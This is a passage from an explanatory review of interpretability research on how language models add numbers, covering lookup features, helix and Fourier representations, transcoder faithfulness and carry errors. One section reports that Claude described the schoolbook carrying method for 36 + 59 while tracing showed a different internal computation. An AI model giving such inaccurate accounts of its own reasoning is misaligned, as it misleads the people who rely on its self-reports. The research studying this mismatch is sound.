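Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the whole last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing "~30" or "~59" did the reverse. This is good evidence that the paths are separate, though some agreement with the graph was inevitable. Because the experiment holds attention fixed and sets the MLP outputs in the chosen layers directly, a direct connection in the graph is almost certain to show up. Effects further along, especially changes in the answer, are more informative.

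When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "_6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 could have come from adding the remaining 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). But suppressing "_9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would have given, and they warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the rough path were left.

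The connections also apply to sums other than 36 + 59. The researchers could make sense of most of the fixed connection strengths among features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. For instance, "ends in 5" features receive input from "7 + 8" features as well as from "6 + 9" features. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers. The 18-layer model has the same families of features, but they are less precise, and it gets 98.6 percent of the sums right.

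Both of these models are Anthropic's own. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, from another developer, has very similar circuitry for a different task in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. This supports the general method more than the account of addition. For addition, the closest outside evidence is the similar mix of rough and last-digit patterns in Llama's neurons.

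### The same lookup feature in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations that each last 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active when the model predicts that an observation starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in a spreadsheet where a cost rises by about 9,000 a month, from 26,880 to 35,820.

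The best-studied example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model has features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0. These features feed several of those it uses for "36+59", including both lookups.

The experimenters let the model continue the citation after the first digit of the year. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the rest:

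| Change to the model | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "_6 + _9" | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| Replace "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

The replacement is the more convincing test because inserting a different entry of the addition table changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the new entry. The researchers report no such test for the astronomical table or the spreadsheet, where the only evidence is that the feature is active in the right place.

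This reuse makes "shallow" a misleading word for the method, if it means that the method depends on the surface form of a problem. Such a method would work for "36+59=" and fail for a citation. The lookup feature performs a narrow computation, but the model uses it in many contexts, and Lindsey and colleagues describe this reuse as a generalizable abstraction. "Shallow" can also mean that a calculation has few steps in a row, which reuse doesn't rule out. Reuse also doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies the two numbers to add. Those tasks may well involve more steps than the addition itself, and Lindsey and colleagues leave them to future work.

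### Nine as an intermediate result

The output of one lookup can also be the input to another. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. The graph contains a lookup feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9. The second depends on the 9 that the first produces, so the two steps run in series within a single forward pass.

This creates a difficulty that "36+59=" doesn't have. By default, the "4 + 5" features raise the score of 9 as the next token, which would be the wrong answer here. Other features, active when a sum is about to be multiplied, strengthen both lookups and activate a feature for 9 as an intermediate result. That feature passes the 9 on and slightly lowers its score as an answer, but the strongest influences against 9 come from error nodes. The graph therefore explains where the support for 27 comes from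 better than it explains why the model doesn't output 9. It also covers only one prompt, with small numbers whose sums and products are common in text.

### Claude's explanation of how it got 95

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation, then asked how it had gotten the answer. It described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. But when they traced how it produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same input, lookup and sum features as in the short prompt.

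Their explanation is that the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever internal method produced them. The reply correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, and a model that wrote out those steps before answering might use them. But the reply is not evidence of what happened in the forward pass that produced 95.

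### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the features don't capture all of the computation. The 30-million-feature transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, and the simplified diagrams leave out many of the features it does capture.

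The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show that information about 36 and 59 reaches the equals sign but not why the attention heads moved it there. This probably matters little when a prompt contains only two numbers, and more in a citation full of page numbers and dates. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of this. A head's attention score depends on the state at two positions, and the paper splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In a multiple-choice question, for example, it found that certain heads attend to the right option because "correct answer" features are active there. The method doesn't yet automatically show why a head doesn't attend to the other positions.

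Cross-layer transcoders also tend to shorten paths, which is a more serious problem for the question of serial depth. Part of this shortening is deliberate, since a single cross-layer feature can represent a whole chain of layers that amplify the same feature. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter path may not match the structure of the original model.

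*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the same mechanism can remove real intermediate steps. The test case is a tiny network, built by hand, that takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features had become a lookup table for combinations of the four inputs, and they wrote the final result directly. A researcher who trusted the resulting graph would conclude that the network uses a one-step table, when it actually takes two steps.

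The penalty on active features encourages this because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write one such vector would have a total of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature also writes what a later one would have written, whether or not the original model works that way.

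The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. According to a forum post on the same work, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders did not have this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. One commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the tiny network on inputs other than yes and no.

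Lookup features could also be artifacts of repeated training data. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate the absolute value function and repeated one input many times in the training data. The transcoders developed a special feature for that input, although absolute value is computed the same way for every input. Olah calls the note very preliminary. The "_6 + _9" feature is unlikely to be this kind of artifact, because it covers a hundred different sums even with the numbers in a fixed order, and replacing it changed the year in the citation as predicted. A feature for a single common sum, such as 4 + 5, is more likely to be one.

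None of this work tested the addition graph. If path-shortening affects it, the lookup from "_6" and "_9" to "ends in 5" may hide a longer calculation of the last digit, perhaps using a circular representation of numbers. The threshold argument explains why the model needs at least one stage between the inputs and the sum, but does not limit how many it can have. The few stages in the graph are therefore better read as a minimum for Haiku's serial depth on this problem than as a full count of its steps.

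## Addition as rotation: the rival account of the same calculations

The last digit of a running total returns to 0 after 9, like the hand of a clock completing a turn. A model that stores numbers as positions on circles can therefore add them by adding angles, without a table of digit pairs. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B use a form of this "Clock" algorithm for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The idea comes from tiny networks trained only on addition that wraps around. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these networks add on several circles at once because a single circle gives the neighbours of the right answer almost as high a score.

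GPT-J gets 80.5 percent of these sums right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. Nikankin and colleagues found 23 percent for GPT-J and 30 percent for Pythia. The scores are presumably higher here because the sums use smaller numbers and the prompt includes the instruction "Output ONLY a number", which improved the scores a good deal.

### Waves in GPT-2's answers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found circular patterns in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 percent of unseen sums right. For prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93", they converted the output of each attention block and MLP into scores for all possible answers. Some outputs favoured every number close to the correct answer, 108, while others favoured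 numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured all even numbers.

A Fourier transform splits such a pattern of scores into waves. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at every tenth number, so it can raise the scores of 8, 18, 28 and so on. A wave with a period of several hundred has one broad peak around numbers of roughly the right size. In GPT-2-XL, a few short waves stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Fourier features are parts of the internal state that represent numbers through a few such waves.

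Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured the model's accuracy:

| Waves removed | From the MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The model's errors show that long waves carry the size of the answer and short waves carry its last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With long waves removed from its MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. With short waves removed from attention, it was off by less than 6.

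The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text, not on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, no short waves appeared, and the model reached 94.4 percent accuracy, with many of its wrong answers off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54 percent, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when they gave it the number vectors of a model already trained on text and kept those vectors fixed.

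Nikankin and colleagues object that this model had extra training on arithmetic, which may have changed its method. This is a fair objection to how the table above divides the calculation, because attention does little of the calculating in the other models in this dispute. It is less serious for the waves, because Zhou and colleagues found the same short periods in GPT-J and in Phi-2, another small model, after showing them only four worked examples.

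### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the running state on a number's own token, just after the first layer of GPT-J. Short waves were again prominent, but the state also had a component that grew roughly in a straight line with the number. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, a shape like a corkscrew. Their formula uses four circles that share one line:

helix(a) = C · B(a)

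B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers that depend only on a, and C is a fixed matrix that converts the list into a full state vector, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. The periods 2, 5 and 10 were chosen because those waves were prominent. The period 100 was chosen partly because its wave was strong and partly on the assumption that a model trained on decimal numbers would use it.

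Prominent waves alone are weak evidence for the rotation account. The wave with period 2 appears when the analysis covers the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 but disappears when it covers 361 numbers. *Convergent Evolution* also reports that number representations in language models universally show such waves, but that only certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer let a linear classifier separate the numbers by remainder.

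Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They changed the first number in a sum, ran the model, replaced the state on that number's token with the helix for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They repeated the test with the original number's real state and with a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions in which the states vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

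| Task | Real state | Helix | PCA baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, dropping the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, a helix built from nine functions preserves most of what the model uses. The formula's flexibility doesn't explain the fit, because a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still beat the baseline on the rest. But the helix does worse than the baseline on division, multiplication and the small equation, so the model's representation of numbers must have some structure that the formula leaves out.

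### 36 + 59 on four circles

On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The number 36 has the same position as 6, which is 216°, and 59 has the same position as 9, which is 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn and 180°, which is the position of 5. The other circles work the same way:

| Period | Turn per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
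| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

If the model could read angles exactly, the last circle would be enough on its own, since 342 ÷ 3.6 is 95. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° turns 95 into 96 or 94. On the circle with period 10, the reading stays correct until the error exceeds 18°. The last circle therefore only has to give an approximate answer, and the circles with smaller periods determine which nearby number is correct.

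The same problem may explain why a model would use circles rather than add positions along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding points on it. The line fit very well (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, compared with over 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

The circles have a gap too, because they can't distinguish sums that differ by 100. For example, 60 + 59 = 119 falls at 68.4° on the largest circle, the same position as 19. Something else has to supply the hundred, perhaps the linear term. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that what many of the output neurons promote varies with a period of 200, and they suggest that this separates sums below 100 from those above.

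### From two helices to an answer in GPT-J

The main analysis concerns GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's. The model represents each number as a helix on that number's token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

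Twenty of the network's 448 attention heads account for 84 percent of the effect of all of them. Eleven of the 20 carry the input helices, five write the helix for the sum towards the output late in the network, and four do some of both. The division between MLPs that build the helix for the sum and MLPs that read it is based on two measurements. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix fits the MLPs' output increasingly well, and most of that output affects the answer only through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix fits less well, and more of the output affects the answer directly.

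Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total. The model can still answer 80 percent of the prompts when all the other neurons are set to their average values. They modelled each neuron's input as a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves have the same four periods as the helix. This model uses 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to describe its behaviour on 10,000 sums. When they replaced the neurons' real values with the fitted ones, the language model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values.

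Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, with 45.7 percent too small and 27.9 percent too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage of the calculation rather than to a failure to carry, because answers that were 10 too small were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. The strongest wave in the final logits usually has a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score well, and a slight general bias toward smaller numbers makes the lower one a more common error. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, they were always off by a multiple of 10.

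These errors fit the rotation account, but they would fit the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku just as well.

### The multiplication nobody has found

To rotate one angle by another, the model would need something like the identity

cos(x + y) = cos(x) · cos(y) − sin(x) · sin(y)

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers. Copying the helices to the same place isn't enough, because adding cos(x) to cos(y) doesn't give cos(x + y). Some component has to multiply values that come from different numbers, or approximate the product. Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesise that the MLPs do this but could not isolate the step. They have good evidence for the input helices, and for a helix of the sum a few layers later, and they infer the rotation in between.

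The neuron fits don't fill this gap. Their formula includes waves in a + b, so it can describe a neuron that responds to the sum without explaining how the network computed the sum. The earlier neurons depend more on the separate numbers, as the account predicts, but many other ways of combining two numbers would produce the same pattern.

The evidence for the helix is also weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix describes the input numbers well but describes the state at the last token much less well than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B include patterns unlike any in GPT-J, and think Llama probably uses a modified method. In a post about *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni expects that language models use several algorithms coupled together. Some of the disagreement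 with Nikankin and colleagues may come from the choice of model, since each side did its most detailed work on the model that better suits its account.

### Heuristics or the visible parts of a rotation?

Suppose the input to a neuron follows the wave cos(3.6° × (s − 65)), where s is the sum, and the neuron is active only when this value exceeds 0.58. The neuron is then active for sums from 50 to 80, and its activations on a grid of number pairs look exactly like a range heuristic. A wave with period 10 and a higher threshold gives a neuron for sums that end in 8, and a wave with period 2 gives one for even sums. So we would expect to see range and modulo rules if the neurons took their input from a helix.

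Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves exist, but they call Fourier features "only a partial view" because the models also use many other features, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark see the same kind of evidence as a sign that models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms.

Ameisen and colleagues take a position between the two accounts. Several of the features they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are heuristics in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues, since each contributes its own rough prediction directly to the output. Together, though, the features look like high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. Some also have grids similar to those of GPT-J's neurons.

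This reconciliation does not account for some important features in Haiku that respond to numbers with fixed leading digits, such as numbers that begin with 9 or with 95. The numbers that begin with 9 are 9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on, in blocks that get longer and further apart. Enough waves could reproduce this pattern over a limited range, but a handful with fixed periods cannot. Ameisen and colleagues take such features as a sign that the helix is an approximation that misses part of what the model represents. They also warn that some of the less important periodic features could be by-products of how the model stores numbers and play no part in its method.

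The Llama 3 8B neuron for subtractions with results from 150 to 180 raises a similar problem. If it followed only a wave with period 100, it would respond as strongly to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Only a third of the subtractions in those three ranges have results between 150 and 180, far below the 60 percent that Nikankin and colleagues required for the label. The neuron must therefore also use the linear term, a longer wave or something outside the helix. This kind of difference is hard to see in sums that never exceed 198.

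The rotation account has no obvious counterpart to the rules for identical operands or to the division neurons that respond to a few unrelated results. So the two accounts agree on much of addition but not on arithmetic as a whole. Where they agree, rotation is the more informative description, because a few periods determine what any neuron can respond to, whereas a heuristic can be any pattern.

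### A cluster of neurons that adds up to an angle

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic and a heuristic camp and tries to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B. But both camps already agree that, roughly, attention delivers the numbers and later MLPs produce the answer. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence of a connection, because they show how rules in single neurons can form a rotation.

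Two of these neurons respond to parity, one when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if parity helps separate numbers that lie close together on the larger circles.

The neurons with period 5 each add a vector to the running state, and these vectors point in different directions in a plane. For 18 + 4, they add up to a vector that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, so no single neuron has to compute that direction. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same for their own remainders at the same time.

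Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping these 28 and switching off the rest of the neurons in the layer's MLP cut accuracy to 86 percent. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the group probably lacks some neurons with longer periods.

Llama's MLPs could also perform the missing multiplication. Each neuron computes two values from the running state and multiplies them, which GPT-J's neurons cannot do. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each of the two inputs, as the trigonometric identity requires. In plain addition, however, both values in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the identity remains unconfirmed in the task it was meant to explain.

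Goodfire, where many of the researchers are based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, because steering required amplification. In *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues found that how closely a model's representation of the answer follows sine waves predicts how accurate its arithmetic is. This correlation fits the rotation account, but a bag of heuristics that reads its input from those waves would also produce it.

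### An experiment with half a number

The two accounts would make different predictions about a number outside the model's vocabulary. In 36 + 59, an experimenter could move the first number on every circle to the position of 36.5, which is a turn of 18° on the circle with period 10. If the model rotates angles, the answer should also turn by 18° on that circle, and the model should give 95 and 96 similar probabilities. The shift should be the same for any second number. If the model instead uses separate detectors for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 9", both might stay inactive or one might determine the answer, and the result should vary from one pair of digits to the next.

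A second test would replace the neurons that build the sum with the exact trigonometric formula, computed only from the helices of the two inputs. The sums the model still got right would show how much rotation can explain, and the rest would show how much depends on leading digits and other features. The neuron fits in GPT-J come close to this test, but their formula already contains the sum. The steering in Llama comes close to the first test, but it sets the circles to whole numbers after the model has added.

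### Adding first and wrapping afterwards

Llama 3.1 8B also represents the months in a circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds first and then converts the sum to a month. It does not turn halfway round the circle in a single step, although small transformers can learn addition of this kind.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the internal state from month questions into plain addition prompts. In over 60 percent of cases, the model then output the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. It never output a month. At the last token, the sum is present from layer 18, but the circle of months becomes readable only around layers 22 to 25.

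The detour makes the model less accurate. It answers 82 percent of month questions correctly when the offset is at most 12, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes December, which would make no difference if the model rotated around a circle of months. For questions it got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, the same copying revealed the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, where the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

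Goodfire explains the detour by arguing that a network has a limited number of parameters, so training favours one addition module that serves many tasks over a separate circle calculation for each. If so, training led to an extra serial step and some loss of accuracy because this solution needs fewer separate mechanisms. The extra step takes only a few of the 32 layers, so the example provides little evidence about long serial procedures, but it counts against the idea that training simply favours the fewest steps.

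## Long addition: guessing the carry from the next digit

A model that writes a sum digit by digit starts with the leading digit, which can depend on every digit of the numbers being added. For example, 147 + 255 is 402, but 147 + 251 is 398. The numbers being added differ only in their units digits, yet the answer starts with 4 in one case and 3 in the other. The schoolbook method works out every carry before it reaches the hundreds, whereas the forward pass that produces a language model's hundreds digit has to anticipate any carry from further right.

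Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models manage this with a shortcut that uses only the next column to the right. Let t be the sum of the digits in that column and k the number of numbers in the sum. For up to ten numbers, the carry that enters the column is between 0 and k − 1, so the carry that leaves it is between

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + k − 1) / 10⌋

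where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are equal, the carry is certain. If they differ, the rule picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either way, 1 carries to the hundreds, and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so 1 carries to the hundreds only if there is a carry from the units. One digit of lookahead isn't enough to determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4, so the rule gets the first digit wrong half the time in such cases.

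### How often one digit is not enough

With two numbers, the carry is undecided only if t is 9. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be up to 2, so the carry is undecided if t ends in 8 or 9, and with four numbers, if t ends in 7, 8 or 9. If the digits are random, t is equally likely to end in any digit, so with k numbers the share of undecided cases is (k − 1)/10. Deciding those cases by coin toss gives an error rate of (k − 1)/20.

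Baeumel and colleagues predict fewer errors because they treat all possible values of t as equally likely. Two digits can have 19 different sums, and only a sum of 9 leaves the carry undecided, so they put the undecided share at 1 in 19. But 9 is the most common sum. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, and only one adds up to 0.

If three tens digits add up to 9, a carry from the units will usually bring the total to at least 10, because three random digits add up to 10 or more in 78 percent of cases. Guessing that the tens will carry is therefore better than tossing a coin. The table compares these predictions with the measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use one token per digit. Each row covers 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers, with one solved example in the prompt.

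| Numbers added | Carry undecided | Coin toss | Best guess | Prediction by Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 95.5% | 97% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 96.6% | 93% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 95.1% | 88% | 81.4% | 90.7% |

When adding two numbers, both models do better than any method that ignores the units digits could, so those digits must have some influence. In the published abstract, Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on performance, but in a later version of the study they report that the newer Gemma-2-9B scores 98.8 percent without a solved example and 99.2 percent with one.

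When adding four numbers, Mistral does worse than the coin toss, so a short lookahead can't be the only problem. Accuracy on the whole answer falls much faster, from 96.5 percent with two numbers to 43.7 percent with four.

Another possible cause is that some of the numbers never reach the place where the model needs them. In the more recent *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. It got at most 12 percent right, although every answer was a single token and required no lookahead. In 62 percent of the problems, at most one of the three numbers ever became the top prediction after an attention block. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model usually solves two-number problems even though often only one of the numbers shows up this way. The study also doesn't test the lookahead rule, and its main model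 dates from 2022.

### Which sums go wrong

The best evidence for the rule is where the errors occur. Baeumel and colleagues sorted sums of two numbers by what happens in the tens column and gave the models 100 sums of each kind, without a solved example. These are the accuracies for the hundreds digit:

| Example | Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
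| 236 + 125 = 361 | less than 9 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | more than 9 | No | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the mistakes are in the last two rows, as the rule predicts. But the rule cannot distinguish these two rows, because it doesn't use the units. A model that followed the rule and carried in 60 percent of such cases would be right 60 percent of the time in one row and 40 percent in the other. At any carry rate, the two accuracies would add up to about 100 percent, but they add up to 148 for Mistral and 167 for Gemma.

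Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' internal states when the models write the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the final digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time at every layer, and the tens digit notably more often. They conclude that the models disregard the units. However, a model could use the units to estimate that 47 + 55 is a little over 100 without representing the final 2.

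Some of the wrong answers suggest that the models keep track of the sum's rough size. When they wrongly start the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, they tend to continue it as 391, which is much closer to the correct 401 than 301 is. When they wrongly start the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4, they tend to give 400 rather than 498, and the correct sum is 398.

### The carry as a noisy estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that fits these details better. They suggest that the model estimates a continuous quantity,

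Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

where t₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, t₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 251, it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so there is no carry. If the model's estimate contains random noise, it will often land on the wrong side of 1 in both cases, and the digit will be off by one.

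They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which also uses one token per digit, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number and were rare halfway between whole numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the errors best (R² = 0.80).

At this noise level, looking one digit ahead is a fair approximation of what the model does. The next column changes Φ in steps of 0.1, which is twice the noise, and the column after it changes Φ in steps of 0.01, which the noise usually hides. For two-number sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the formula gives an accuracy of about 69 percent with a carry from the units and 76 percent without one. Both are well above half, like the measured figures, and fairly close to Mistral's, though that may be luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and task.

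The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the noise blurs even the next column, which would explain why a model can do worse than the lookahead rule when adding many numbers.

To test whether the model uses this estimate, Wen and colleagues pushed its final internal state toward a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit, and borderline cases needed a smaller push than clear ones. They also used probes to read the column sum and Φ from the final state, then computed the digit from them. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one made 96.0 percent of the digits right, compared with 90.5 percent when they corrected the column sum instead, so the carry is the less accurate part. They haven't traced how earlier layers arrive at the estimate.

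### One digit or three digits per token

Llama 3 8B made no mistakes on the sums whose tens digits add up to 9. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to work out all three digits before it writes any of them. To recreate the difficulty, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers, which Llama splits into two tokens each. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write 223 first. The 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 is 9. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for such sums but not for sums where the carry starts in the hundreds. Longer tokens therefore confine the problem to the boundaries between tokens.

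A model with one-digit tokens has less to compute in each pass, because it can leave the later digits to later passes. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues describe groups of neurons that reflect this difference. In Llama 3 8B, which has to produce the whole answer at once, they found a group for each of the three digit places. In Gemma 2 9B, when it writes the hundreds digit, they found a large group for the hundreds that lasts to the final layer, a group for the tens that is large only in layers 28 to 31, and no group for the units.

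This pattern fits a one-digit lookahead, with the tens group perhaps supplying the carry. But Gemma 2 9B gets about 99 percent of first digits right, which is more than a strict one-digit lookahead allows. Perhaps the units affect the answer through a rough estimate of size, and a search for neurons that distinguish 7 + 5 from 7 + 1 could miss that effect.

Three-digit tokens can also misalign the columns. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5 groups digits from the left, so 1300000 becomes 130, 000 and 0. In 600000 + 700000 = 1300000, the first token of the answer therefore covers different decimal places from the first tokens of the numbers being added. Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced the grouping to start from the right.

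### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues asked seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits each and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most systems made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

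Most mistakes were of two kinds. One is the misalignment error, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The typical shift is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use three-digit tokens, and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one-digit tokens. GPT-5 is significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, so that no shorter token is left over.

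In a close carry error, the model carries when the next column, including any carry into it, totals 9, or fails to carry when it totals 10. These are exactly the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the threshold. Together, the two kinds account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Some close carries would be easy for the lookahead rule. For example, 5 + 5 carries a 1 whether or not a carry arrives from the right. Bie and colleagues don't report errors on these cases separately from errors on cases like 147 + 255, although comparing the two would help to decide between a strict one-digit rule and a noisy estimate.

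They do show that close carry errors are largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it correctly adds a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2 percent per close carry, it would get 74 percent of sums with 15 close carries right. Sums of numbers with about 75 digits typically have that many. The formula fits Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models are less likely to fail at the last close carry, which has the fewest digits to its right.

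These results are weaker evidence about a single forward pass than the experiments on small models are, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they answer, even when the prompt asks only for a number.

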